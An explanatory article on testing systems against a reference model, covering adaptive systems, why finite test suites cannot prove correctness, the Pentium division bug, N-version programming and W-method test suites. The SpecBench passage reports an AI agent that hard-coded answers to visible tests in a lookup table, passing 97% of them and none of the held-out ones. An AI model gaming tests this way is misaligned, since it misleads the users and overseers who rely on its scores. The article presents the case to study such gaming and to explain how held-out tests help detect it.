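# Testing adaptive systems against a reference model: what finite tests can and cannot show

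## Reference models, test suites and adaptive systems

Reference-model testing checks a system by comparing its outputs with outputs that count as correct for the same inputs. The *system under test* is the program, controller or trained machine-learning model being checked. The *reference model* is the specification, program or trusted system that supplies the correct outputs. The *test suite* is the finite set of inputs on which the tester compares the two. If the system's response depends on earlier inputs as well as the latest one, the suite contains whole input sequences.

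A reference model saves testers from working out the right answer by hand for every test. Once it exists, a computer can run the comparisons unattended. The results are harder to interpret when the system changes its own behaviour in use, because the system people use then differs from the one that was tested. For example, a controller may retune itself in flight, or a software agent may keep notes on past jobs.

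### Comparisons in software, control and machine learning

Cedar is Amazon's language for writing rules about who may do what to which record. The production code is written in Rust and has to be fast. The developers also keep a version about a tenth as long in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to prove theorems about a program. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how they generate millions of random policies and access requests, send each to both versions and compare the results. Any disagreement means there is a bug, and the paper calls agreement "a piece of evidence" that the two versions match. Their automated testing found 21 bugs, ten of them through these comparisons.

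Policies and requests drawn independently at random mostly refer to things that don't exist, so they test the error handling heavily and the core logic very little. The team therefore generates a schema first, then data and policies that fit it. The reference also needed checking. While writing proofs about the Lean model, the developers found four bugs in Cedar's policy validator, including one that could have kept it from ever finishing. The correctness of the reference is therefore an assumption, though often a good one.

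Control engineers run the same kind of comparison when they move a controller from a simulation to the computer that will run it. For a model wind turbine with a 1.8-metre rotor, Sinner, Petrović and Pao (2022), in *Implementation of Advanced Wind Turbine Controllers for Scaled Turbine Testing*, recorded the inputs to the simulated controller, fed them to the rewritten software, and checked its outputs against those of the original. This comparison did not measure the software's speed. When they later ran the software on the real control hardware, connected to a simulated turbine, they found that its optimisation step took longer there than on a desktop computer, and they had to adjust how far ahead the controller planned.

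Test suites vary enormously in size. *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) compares a MATLAB reference with its Simulink translation in five scenarios. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to port a verified C compiler from one proof language to another. They compared 202 of its functions with the originals on 37.4 million inputs, and the results were bit-for-bit identical. The researchers present this as evidence that the port is faithful, but state that they have no machine-checked proof of equivalence.

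Many systems that handle continuous quantities can't be expected to match a reference model bit for bit. *Model Based Design Environment for Launcher Upper Stage GNC Development* (2018) reports that the results of rocket control software run on its target processor differed from the simulation by about 10^-14, which is small enough to accept. Tests also need to allow for small differences in timing. If an output jumps from 0 to 1 a few milliseconds late, it differs from the reference by the full 1 during the delay, though the delay may be harmless. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses two tolerances, τ for time and ε for value. Roughly, every output value of one system must have a counterpart in the other that is within τ in time and ε in value. The method starts both systems from the same initial conditions,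 gives them the same inputs, and searches for a case that exceeds these tolerances.

Language models raise a further difficulty, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Many companies sell access to openly released models over the internet, and the buyer sees only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took the weights that Meta had published for its Llama models as the reference P and the seller's service as the system under test Q, and asked whether the two produce the same distribution of answers. Their statistic estimates the quantity

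D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2·S(P, Q),

where S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, one from each named source, and similarity is the number of positions at which the answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If P and Q are the same distribution, the three terms cancel and D is zero. The reverse does not hold with this measure of similarity: two different distributions can also give zero. In the summer of 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 services.

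A difference in distribution isn't always a fault, though. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies points out that honest sellers also choose their own sampling settings and default instructions, usually without documenting them. The reference then has to be a set of acceptable configurations, and tolerating that variation makes a test less sensitive. In two simulated set-ups, an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues, calibrated to the wider set, never caught a seller who answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. The company's own method caught the main substitutes in 33% and 89% of simulated audits in the same set-ups. The company ran both tests, so the margin deserves some caution, but the trade-off between tolerance and sensitivity is hard to avoid.

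### What makes a system adaptive

The *state* of a system is everything inside it that can affect its next output, including learned parameters and stored memory. Its *history* is the sequence of inputs it has received since its last reset. A system in state s that receives input x outputs g(s, x) and moves to state f(s, x). A *version* is the system at one moment, with its parameters and memory held fixed. It is the function from x to g(s, x) for a particular s.

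An adaptive system is easy to confuse with three other things. One is a system with memory, such as a vending machine. Pressing the button releases a can only after someone has paid, so the machine's response depends on what came before. But its specification covers that dependence, and the machine returns to its starting state after each sale. The same coins and presses will produce the same can next year.

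Outputs can also vary at random, without any adaptation. A language model with frozen parameters may give two answers to one prompt from the same state. Unpredictable timing has a similar effect in ordinary software. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, recount how NASA's Remote Agent, a program that controlled a space probe, froze in flight after about 610 documented tests on the ground. Two parts of the program had interacted in an order that had not occurred in testing. Menzies and Pecheur call this internal non-determinism, meaning that the tester controls the inputs but not the result. Repeating a test helps here because the set of possible outcomes stays the same each time.

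A fixed system can also face a changing environment. A spam filter whose parameters never change will do worse as spammers change their wording, even though it treats any given message exactly as it did on the first day. The change is in the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in real use. The *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) sensibly puts "Locked and Adaptive AI-Based Systems" and drift testing under separate headings. Gain-scheduled flight control is probably a fixed system too, because the controller looks up preset settings for the current flight conditions, and the same conditions always give the same settings. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) contrasts it with "truly adaptive" control, which learns during operation.

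Schumann and Taramarcaz's *Towards Systematic Testing of Complex Interacting Systems* defines an adaptive system as one that can change its behaviour while running, "based on its previous reaction to its environment", when an internal reasoning process determines that the change would benefit its goals. The paper contrasts this with conventional systems, which begin each new input sequence from the same initial state. An adaptive system never returns to its initial state, so every earlier input may affect the next output. Its behaviour looks non-deterministic to an observer who sees one decision without the history, but the paper adds that one can treat the system as deterministic given its entire history.

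One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from its conversations with users. Another example, an Amazon recruiting tool that preferred men, fits less well. By their own account, the tool was initially trained on a database of former applicants, and a bias from that stage is a defect the system had before it was put into use, not a change that happened during use.

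The clause about goals and reasoning is also narrower than a tester needs. A thermostat that adjusts its own set point by a fixed formula does no reasoning, but old tests of it still become outdated. Other definitions omit the clause. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, requires only that a system can change its behaviour at runtime, which, read literally, might include the vending machine. The useful definition for testing lies between these two. An *adaptive system* is one whose response to the same input changes in use because of what it has experienced. The *adaptation rule* is the fixed procedure by which it changes its parameters, memory or code. Mathematically, this is still a system with memory, and where to draw the line is partly a matter of convention. A system counts as adaptive if the changes it retains carry over into later, separate jobs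 and no reset in ordinary use undoes them.

Adaptation takes several forms:

- Online parameter updates: the system adjusts numbers inside itself as inputs arrive, like a flight controller that re-estimates how the aircraft responds.
- Stored memory: the parameters stay put, but the system writes records and reads them back later. An AI agent that saves a customer's preferences works this way.
- Self-edited instructions or code: an agent rewrites its own standing instructions, or the scripts it will run next time. The adaptation rule is then whatever fixed machinery carries out the edits.
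- Periodic retraining with replacement: developers train a new model, often on data from use, and swap it in for the old one.

The last form is a borderline case. Each released model is fixed, but the service people use keeps changing, so the classification depends on which of the two is being tested. Small updates can matter. Gao and colleagues trained one Llama model further on computer code, then tested its output on an unrelated task, continuing passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, the output had changed enough for their test to detect the difference more than half the time.

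### An alarm that moves its own threshold

A simple alarm illustrates most of what follows. It reads a level as a whole number from 0 to 200. The reference model sounds whenever the reading is 100 or more. The adaptive alarm sounds whenever the reading is at or above a threshold, which starts at 100. Each time a reading is below the threshold by 10 or less, the threshold rises by 1. With the threshold at 100, a reading of 95 leaves the alarm silent and raises the threshold to 101. A reading of 60 leaves the alarm silent and the threshold unchanged, while a reading of 120 sounds the alarm and also leaves the threshold unchanged. A designer might add this rule to reduce nuisance alarms, reasoning that a level hovering just under the threshold is ordinary background.

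The alarm's whole state is one number, its threshold, and each value of that number gives one version. The adaptation rule is the rise by 1. The alarm can also illustrate four terms used in attempts to get more out of tests or to do without them. A *fault domain* is the set of possible implementations among which a test suite is claimed to detect every faulty one. An example is "all alarms with a single fixed threshold", which excludes the adaptive alarm. *Static verification* proves a property of a fixed version for all inputs in a stated range by analysing the version itself instead of sampling its outputs. For example, someone could read the condition "sound at 100 or more" in the code and conclude that this version is right for every reading. An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves. "The threshold is at least 100" is an invariant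 of the alarm because the threshold only rises, but "the threshold is exactly 100" is not. A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks a system's behaviour during use and can issue a warning or intervene. For the alarm, this could be a second box that runs the reference on the same readings and reports every mismatch.

### Why a conclusion about use needs more than tests

Aviation rules show how deep the usual expectation goes. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, write that safety assurance rests on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins. Adaptive systems put that idea under strain, for a reason that fits into a short argument:

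1. A test suite compares one version of a system with the reference model, on finitely many inputs.
2. In use, the system meets inputs outside the suite, and an adaptive system meets them as later versions of itself.
3. Agreement on the tested inputs does not logically imply agreement on other inputs, and agreement by one version does not imply agreement by another.
4. So a conclusion about behaviour in use needs further assumptions, which connect the tested inputs to the untested ones and the tested version to the later ones.

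The first premise simplifies a little. Long input sequences give the system time to adapt during the test, so a suite of them reaches several versions, but only finitely many, and only along histories the tester chose. The second premise can also fail in part. The alarm has only 201 possible readings, so a tester could try them all, resetting the alarm before each one, and it would match the reference every time. These tests would still not check the later versions, which a slow rise in the level is enough to produce.

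## What agreement on a finite set of inputs proves

Even a system that never changes can match the reference on every test and still go wrong on an untested input. The proof is short and consists of constructing such a system.

### A lookup table that passes any given suite

Let X be the set of possible inputs, R(x) the reference model's output for input x, and T a finite test suite that leaves out at least one input in X. Assume that there are at least two possible outputs. Then:

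1. Run the reference on every input in T and store each input with its output in a table.
2. Choose an untested input u, and an output d that differs from R(u).
3. Build a system S that looks up each input it receives. If the input is in the table, S gives the stored output. If not, S gives d.

The system S agrees with the reference on every input in the test set T but disagrees on u, an input outside T. S looks up its answers in a table instead of performing the reference's calculation, so it could pass a larger test suite with a longer table. In the alarm example, a tester who tried only the hundred readings from 0 to 99 would pass a box that never sounds.

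Many other systems would pass too. If there are n untested inputs and k possible outputs, then kⁿ different input-output rules agree with the reference on T, and only one of them is right everywhere. A hundred tests of the alarm leave 101 readings untried, so 2^101 rules, about 2.5 × 10^30, agree with the reference on those tests. This number doesn't measure how likely the alarm is to be faulty, because engineers don't pick rules at random. But anyone who concludes that the alarm is right on every reading needs a reason beyond the tests to rule out all the other rules.

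The tester fixes the suite first, and the construction then produces a faulty system that passes it. No single faulty system passes every suite, because it must differ from the reference on some input, and any suite containing that input will expose the difference. One disagreement therefore shows that a system differs from the reference, but agreement on anything less than all the inputs can't show that it matches. Dijkstra made this point in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

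### When testing every input is a proof

The word "never" is a little too strong, because if the suite contains every possible input, there is no u left to choose and the construction fails. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, makes this point and adds that tests also prove the absence of bugs on the inputs they cover.

Exhaustive testing proves that a system matches its reference model only if the system stays fixed and its output depends only on the current input. The alarm meets both conditions when its threshold is held at 100, so 201 tests are enough for a proof. Arithmetic circuits can meet them too, but they soon have too many possible inputs to test them all.

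| System under test | Possible inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm with its threshold held at 100 | 201 | Under a microsecond |
| Function of one 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10^9 | About 4 seconds |
| Function of two 27-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^16 | About 7 months |
| Function of two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10^38 (2^128) | About 10^22 years |

Dijkstra's example was a circuit in a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but Dijkstra argued that its users still needed every possible multiplication to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. He concluded that testing the circuit as a black box could never be convincing,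 and that testers had to use what they knew about its internal structure.

Complete testing is harder when a system has memory, because the tests must cover every possible history of inputs. There are infinitely many of these, even for a machine with two buttons. For example, an alarm could count its readings since the last reset, match the reference for the first thousand, and then never sound again. It would pass any test suite whose longest sequence has a thousand readings. Finite tests can rule out such an alarm only with a further assumption, such as a limit on how many states the system has.

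### The Pentium division fault

Intel began selling its Pentium processor in 1993, with a new and faster method of division. Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains how the method works and what went wrong. As in long division, the chip finds the quotient one digit at a time, but it works in base 4 and allows digits from −2 to 2. At each step it uses the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up the next digit in a table with 2,048 entries. It subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. Since digits can be negative, a later step can correct a digit that was slightly too large. But five entries in the table contained 0 instead of 2, an error that no later step can correct.

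Although each division consults the table many times, the chip reached the five bad entries out of 2,048 only in unusual circumstances, which depended on a quirk of its subtraction circuit. Intel put the share of operand pairs that gave a wrong result at 1.14 × 10^-10, or about one in nine billion. Microprocessor Report (1994) adds that this agreed with more than a trillion test cases that Intel had run. At that rate, a billion random divisions have only about an 11% chance of including at least one failure.

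Detecting the fault also required a precise comparison. According to Microprocessor Report, the first 11 binary places after the point were always correct, so the earliest digit that could be wrong was the fourth significant decimal digit. A tester who compared results to three digits would have missed the fault, however many divisions they tried.

Intel discovered the Pentium's division flaw in its own testing in May 1994, considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying pairs of prime numbers, noticed errors in his results. Three different Pentium computers gave a wrong answer for 1/824633702441, while his older computers gave the right one. The older computers were in effect his reference model. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

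Intel's figure of one in nine billion is for random operands, and people don't divide random numbers. If someone takes whole numbers below 100, subtracts a millionth from each and divides one by another, about one division in 400 is wrong by at least one part in a million. The figure was accurate, but customers could learn little from it about how often they would see the fault in their own work.

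Edelman (1996) warns against concluding that this kind of division is too complicated to test. Testers can concentrate on inputs near the boundaries between regions of the table, where mistakes are likely. Bryant's method checks the table, confirming that the remainder always stays in the range from which the division can continue. Edelman doubts whether this method would have worked directly on the Pentium. Both methods do better than random testing because they use knowledge of how the divider works.

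### Programs that really are lookup tables

The Pentium fault was a mistake in a design intended to be correct, whereas the system S is deliberately built from the tests. The objection that no engineer would ship S, and that the proof therefore has little bearing on real systems, is a good one when a person writes the program with the specification in mind. It is weaker when a search process writes many candidate programs and keeps whichever scores best on the tests.

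In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests, which it could run any number of times. Most of these tests checked one feature at a time. The researchers withheld a second set of tests, which combined the same features as a user might but added no requirements beyond the specification. They subtracted each program's pass rate on the withheld tests from its pass rate on the visible ones.

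One task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. An agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line hash table (a lookup table that finds each entry by a short code computed from the input). Its "compiler" computed the code for each source file, looked up the stored output and produced a program that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected the lookup table because it had the better visible score, and a customer who saw only the visible scores would have done the same.

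Deliberate cheating of this sort was rare. More often, an agent wrote code that handled each feature separately but broke when a user combined them. One database program written this way wasn't a lookup table, but its score on the visible tests was just as misleading. It passed all of them but only 35% of the held-out tests. It could join two tables and group rows, but it couldn't group by a column that came from the join.

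The gap between visible and held-out scores tended to be wider for larger programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the researchers' own version. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The researchers attribute the weak fit to differences in structure, noting that some small tasks have features that interact in difficult ways, while some larger ones split easily into separate parts.

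Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of "reward hacking", meaning that an agent raises its score without doing what the user wanted. This interpretation is too strong, because the held-out tests are harder and an honest but limited programmer would also do worse on them. The researchers' follow-up also suggests this. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. For the present question, the motive doesn't matter, because the visible score was poor evidence about other inputs either way.

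The visible score seems to become a poorer guide to the hidden one as the search goes on. Earlier experiments on speeding up code for graphics processors used a piece of code's speed in isolation as the visible measure and its effect on a full training run as the hidden one. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 points after 10 rounds of revision to 57.8 after 100. These experiments measured speed, not correct outputs, but the mechanism should be much the same. Each round of selection favours changes that raise the visible score, even if they help nowhere else.

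### What held-out tests repair

S passes the tests only because its builder had them. A builder can't store answers to tests they have never seen, so a program that does well on held-out tests has probably captured something that carries over to similar inputs. How far it carries over is a statistical question that depends on how the tester chose the held-out inputs.

The proof still applies when some tests are held out, though. The visible and held-out tests together form a larger finite suite, and the same three steps produce a system that passes all of them and fails elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues accept this about their own benchmark, and write that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct in every situation. Held-out tests also become less informative when developers use them to choose between programs. If developers write twenty programs and ship the one with the best held-out score,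 that score is weaker evidence than it would be for a program they had settled on beforehand.

A test suite can also miss a whole category of input. A C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, under close human supervision, passes all of GCC's "torture" suite, over 900 programs that developers use to check real compilers. On the compiler task in SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The held-out score probably overstates its performance, because half of those tests came from the torture suite. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs. For example, the compiler accepted a function call with too many arguments, where GCC reports an error. The torture suite tests only valid programs, but the held-out set included 61 invalid ones, which exposed the problem. If the test writers had overlooked invalid programs, the compiler would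 have done well on both sets.

Writing a suite without such omissions is hard. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) made an average of 74 faulty copies of each of 165 open-source applications, with each copy breaking a single requirement. They then asked AI agents to write test suites from the specifications. The best agent's suites caught 55.5% of the faulty copies, even though 96% of its tests were valid (they passed on the correct program). One faulty copy ignored the second of two file names, and a weaker agent missed it because its test used only one. The researchers deliberately made the faults narrow, so everyday bugs are probably easier to catch.

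### When the reference may be wrong

So far the reference has supplied the right answers. Testers call any means of checking whether an output is correct an *oracle*, and a reference model is one kind. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Elaine Weyuker, 1982) describes programs that have no practical oracle. Some are written to find answers that nobody knows. Nicely's calculations with primes were of this sort. Others produce too much output for anyone to check. In such cases a tester can reject an absurd answer but has no good way to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

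A reference may contain the same mistake that the tester is looking for. The Pentium is a possible example. Intel blamed the five bad entries in its division table on a script that had left them out. Shirriff read the table off the chip under a microscope and concluded that a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmlessly. If he is right, the chip matched the designers' definition, and comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake. Bryant's kind of check doesn't have this weakness because it tests whether the division can continue, without comparing the table to the designers' definition.

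A reference can also mislead by making choices that the specification leaves open. A tester who treats every departure from the reference as a fault will reject good programs. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four AI coding agents a written specification and a reference program for each of 291 tasks. The agents had to write checks that would accept every program that met the specification and reject any that broke it. The researchers told them to treat the specification as the standard but did not say whether the reference met it. No agent's checks judged all the benchmark's programs correctly on more than 63% of the tasks, and a common error was rejecting a program for behaviour that the specification allowed. When the researchers supplied a faulty reference, this success rate fell by 19 to 31 points, because the checks either accepted the fault or rejected the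 correct program.

### Independent programs with the same mistakes

When testers have no oracle, they can have someone else write a second program from the same specification and compare the two programs' outputs. Engineers have also run several such versions side by side in safety-critical systems and chosen an output by vote, which is called N-version programming. In both cases, they hope that people who work separately will make different mistakes, so that when two programs give the same output, it is probably right.

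Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption in 1984. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They conceded that they would have missed a fault common to all 28, but such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion.

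Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. To see how often they should fail together by chance, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all versions of P₀·pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Two or more fail with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured, this works out at about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly 100 standard deviations higher. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

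Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed together. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them debug.

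The count of 1,255 overstates what a comparison of two programs would miss. Each run produced 241 results, and Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any result was wrong. Two versions could therefore fail on the same input in different ways, which a comparison would catch. It would miss only the inputs on which both versions give the same wrong results. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications, and that N-version programming could still be worthwhile.

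Butler and Finelli (1991) report in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that later experiments found the same thing, although critics disputed the experiments' credibility. Butler and Finelli also explain why no experiment is likely to justify assuming independent failures where that assumption matters most. Suppose two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A tester could run them for a hundred years, most likely see no shared failure, and wrongly conclude that they fail independently.

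AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification, now that each costs so little. Language models learn from much of the same public code, which is a reason to expect them to share mistakes, but we can't estimate how many from a 1984 experiment with students. Someone who wants to use one AI-written program as the reference for another should first measure how often both make the same mistakes, by comparing their outputs with answers from an independent source. The Cedar developers checked their reference model by proving properties of it, which didn't depend on a second programmer.

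## Assumptions that let finitely many tests settle every input

Finitely many tests may be enough if the tester can rule out beforehand systems like the lookup table built to pass a given suite. The systems not ruled out form the fault domain. A suite is *complete* for a fault domain if every system in the domain that passes the suite also matches the reference on all other inputs.

Suppose a tester knows that an alarm has a single fixed threshold. Two readings can then determine how it responds to every input. If the alarm is silent at 99, its threshold is above 99, and if it sounds at 100, its threshold is at most 100, so the threshold must be 100. The adaptive alarm can also pass both tests, but the assumption of a fixed threshold excludes it.

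### A turnstile with two states

Most of the theory concerns systems with finitely many states. A *Mealy machine* has a finite set of states, including one starting state, and a finite set of inputs. As before, the current state and input together determine the output and the next state.

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. It accepts two inputs, a coin (c) and a push on the bar (p):

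| State | Coin | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked (start) | No response, becomes unlocked | Bar blocked, stays locked |
| Unlocked | No response, stays unlocked | Bar opens, becomes locked |

If the system under test has at most two states, the input sequences pp, ccp and cpp are enough, provided the tester resets the machine before each one. The bar blocks a push at the start but opens for a push after one coin, so the machine must be in different states at those two moments, and by assumption it has no others. In pp the bar blocks both pushes, so the first push leaves the machine in its starting state. In ccp the bar opens after two coins, so the second coin doesn't change the state. In cpp the bar opens for the first push and blocks the second, so the first push returns the machine to its starting state. Together, these results determine every entry in the table.

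A faulty machine with three states can pass all three tests. If it counts up to two coins and opens once for each, it gives the right outputs for pp, ccp and cpp. But after two coins and two pushes, it opens twice, while the reference opens once.

### The W-method

Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found a general way to build such suites, now known as the W-method. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write the suite as

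T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W,

where the dots mean that the tester takes one sequence from each set and joins them in that order, in every possible combination. The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the largest number of states that the system may have beyond those of the reference.
- P is a *state cover*. It contains the empty sequence and, for every state of the reference, a sequence that leads there from the start.
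- I is the set of inputs, and I^(≤k+1) contains every sequence of at most k + 1 of them, including the empty one.
- W is a *characterisation set*. For any two states of the reference that behave differently, it contains a sequence that produces different outputs from them.

For the turnstile, P contains the empty sequence and c, and W contains only p. With k = 0, the formula gives the three tests above, once the tester drops any sequence that is the beginning of a longer one. With k = 1, it gives six: ppp, pcp, cccp, ccpp, cpcp and cppp. The test ccpp exposes the machine that remembers two coins.

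To see why the method works, suppose that the reference has n states, no two of which behave alike, that the system has at most n + k, and that the system passes. The proof that Kruger and colleagues give then runs roughly as follows:

1. The sequences in P take the reference to n different states, which W tells apart. The system produces the same outputs, so P must take it to n different states too.
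2. At most k of the system's states are left. The shortest route to any of them from the states already reached never visits a state twice, so it has at most k steps. The sequences in P · I^(≤k) therefore reach every state of the system.
3. From each of these states the suite tries every input, which accounts for the extra 1 in k + 1. The tester sees the output directly, and then W identifies the state of the reference that matches the new state of the system.
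4. Now pair each state of the system with the state that the reference reaches by the same inputs. By step 3, any further input produces equal outputs from the two members of a pair and leads to another matching pair. The two starting states form a pair, so the outputs agree for every sequence of inputs, however long.

The matching in step 4 is an invariant. The tests establish it without anyone looking inside the system, which is possible only because step 2 limits how far away an unvisited state can be.

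Every suite needs such a limit. Bonifacio and Moura (2015), in *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites*, show that a large enough faulty machine can pass every test in a given suite. If the reference has n states and the longest test has ℓ inputs, (ℓ + 1) · n states are enough. The faulty machine consists of ℓ + 1 copies of the reference and moves to the next copy each time it receives the next input of that longest test. Only the last copy contains a wrong output, which no test is long enough to reach. For the turnstile's first three tests, this gives eight states. The bound is cautious, since the machine that remembers two coins passes those tests with three states.

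### The cost of extra states

The middle part of the formula makes these suites large. With ten inputs and k = 5, it contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^6 = 1,111,111 sequences. The tester must combine each of them with every sequence in P and W. For a reference with 20 states and three sequences in W, that makes about 67 million tests before removing duplicates.

| Extra states allowed (k) | Middle sequences, 2 inputs | Middle sequences, 10 inputs | Middle sequences, 201 inputs |
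|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 202 |
| 1 | 7 | 111 | 40,603 |
| 2 | 15 | 1,111 | 8,161,204 |
| 5 | 127 | 1,111,111 | 6.6 × 10^13 |

The last column is for a system like the alarm, with 201 possible readings.

A cleverer method can't avoid this growth in general. Edward Moore's combination lock, from his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, shows why. Let the reference be a box with ten digit keys that never opens, which needs only one state. The system under test may be the same box, or it may be a lock that opens after six particular digits in a row and returns to the start after a wrong digit. The lock needs six states to count the correct digits received so far, five more than the reference.

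There are a million possible combinations, and a suite that leaves one out can't distinguish the box from the lock with that combination. A complete suite must therefore contain all million as runs of six consecutive digits. Each key press completes at most one such run, so the suite needs at least a million key presses. The W-method's middle part for k = 5 contains those million sequences and the 111,111 shorter ones. So for a domain that includes every combination lock, the middle part is close to the smallest possible.

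Most systems of interest aren't locks, and testers who know this can use fewer tests. Kruger and colleagues describe a coffee machine with four inputs, a coin and three drink buttons, where the tea button never does anything. For one partly correct model of the machine and k = 2, the W-method gives 112 tests. Leaving the tea and espresso buttons out of the middle part of each test reduces this to 12, including one that shows the model is wrong. Similar reductions are possible if some inputs, such as those for logging in, matter only at the beginning, or if inputs work together in separate groups. But the smaller suite is complete only if the assumption about the inputs is true, and Kruger and colleagues point out that testers can't check this for a black box. They therefore combine several small suites and favour those that have already found errors.

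### Limiting the depth of a fault

Vaandrager and Melse call the interest in suites of this kind "somewhat surprising", because someone who can't look inside a system usually has no sensible way to put a small upper bound on its number of states. Adding one yes-or-no variable to a program may double that number. Hennie had already asked in 1964 for tests that would work when a fault adds many states.

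Vaandrager and Melse propose a limit on depth. They take a set A of input sequences, usually the state cover P, and assume that every state of the system can be reached by one of these sequences followed by at most k further inputs. A fault can therefore add many states, as long as each is within k inputs of a state that A reaches. Their domain also includes every machine in which two sequences from A lead to states that behave alike. A suite that is complete for the combined domain is *k-A-complete*.

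The new domain can include much larger implementations than the old guarantee covers. For example, a model of the FreeBSD 10.2 operating system's TCP server, a program that manages internet connections, has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the old guarantee covers implementations with up to 57 states, while the new domain includes some with as many as 9,309. The tester runs the same W-method suite in both cases, because Vaandrager and Melse prove that it is k-A-complete. The suite is large, with 55 × 2,380 = 130,900 combinations from P and the middle part alone.

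Some methods that produce shorter suites don't have this property. For the turnstile, one of them gives the suite cccp, ccpp, cppp, pcpcp and ppp, which is complete for machines with up to three states. It uses 20 inputs, compared with 22 for the W-method's six tests. Vaandrager and Melse found a five-state machine that passes this shorter suite but goes wrong on cpcp, even though each of its states is within one step of those that A reaches. The W-method's suite includes cpcp, so it catches this fault.

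A limit on depth is still an assumption, but it is easier to believe than a limit on states, because many programming mistakes probably show up soon after the program reaches the relevant part. The six-digit lock's last state can be five steps from the start, so k has to be at least 5 to include it, and the million key presses are still necessary. Vaandrager and Melse also leave open how often real faulty systems fall within their domains for small k. They cite experiments in which other researchers put faults into models of an airbag controller and a train speed monitor. Suites from the W-method and a close relative found more of these faults than random tests did, even among faults outside the domain for which the suites were complete.

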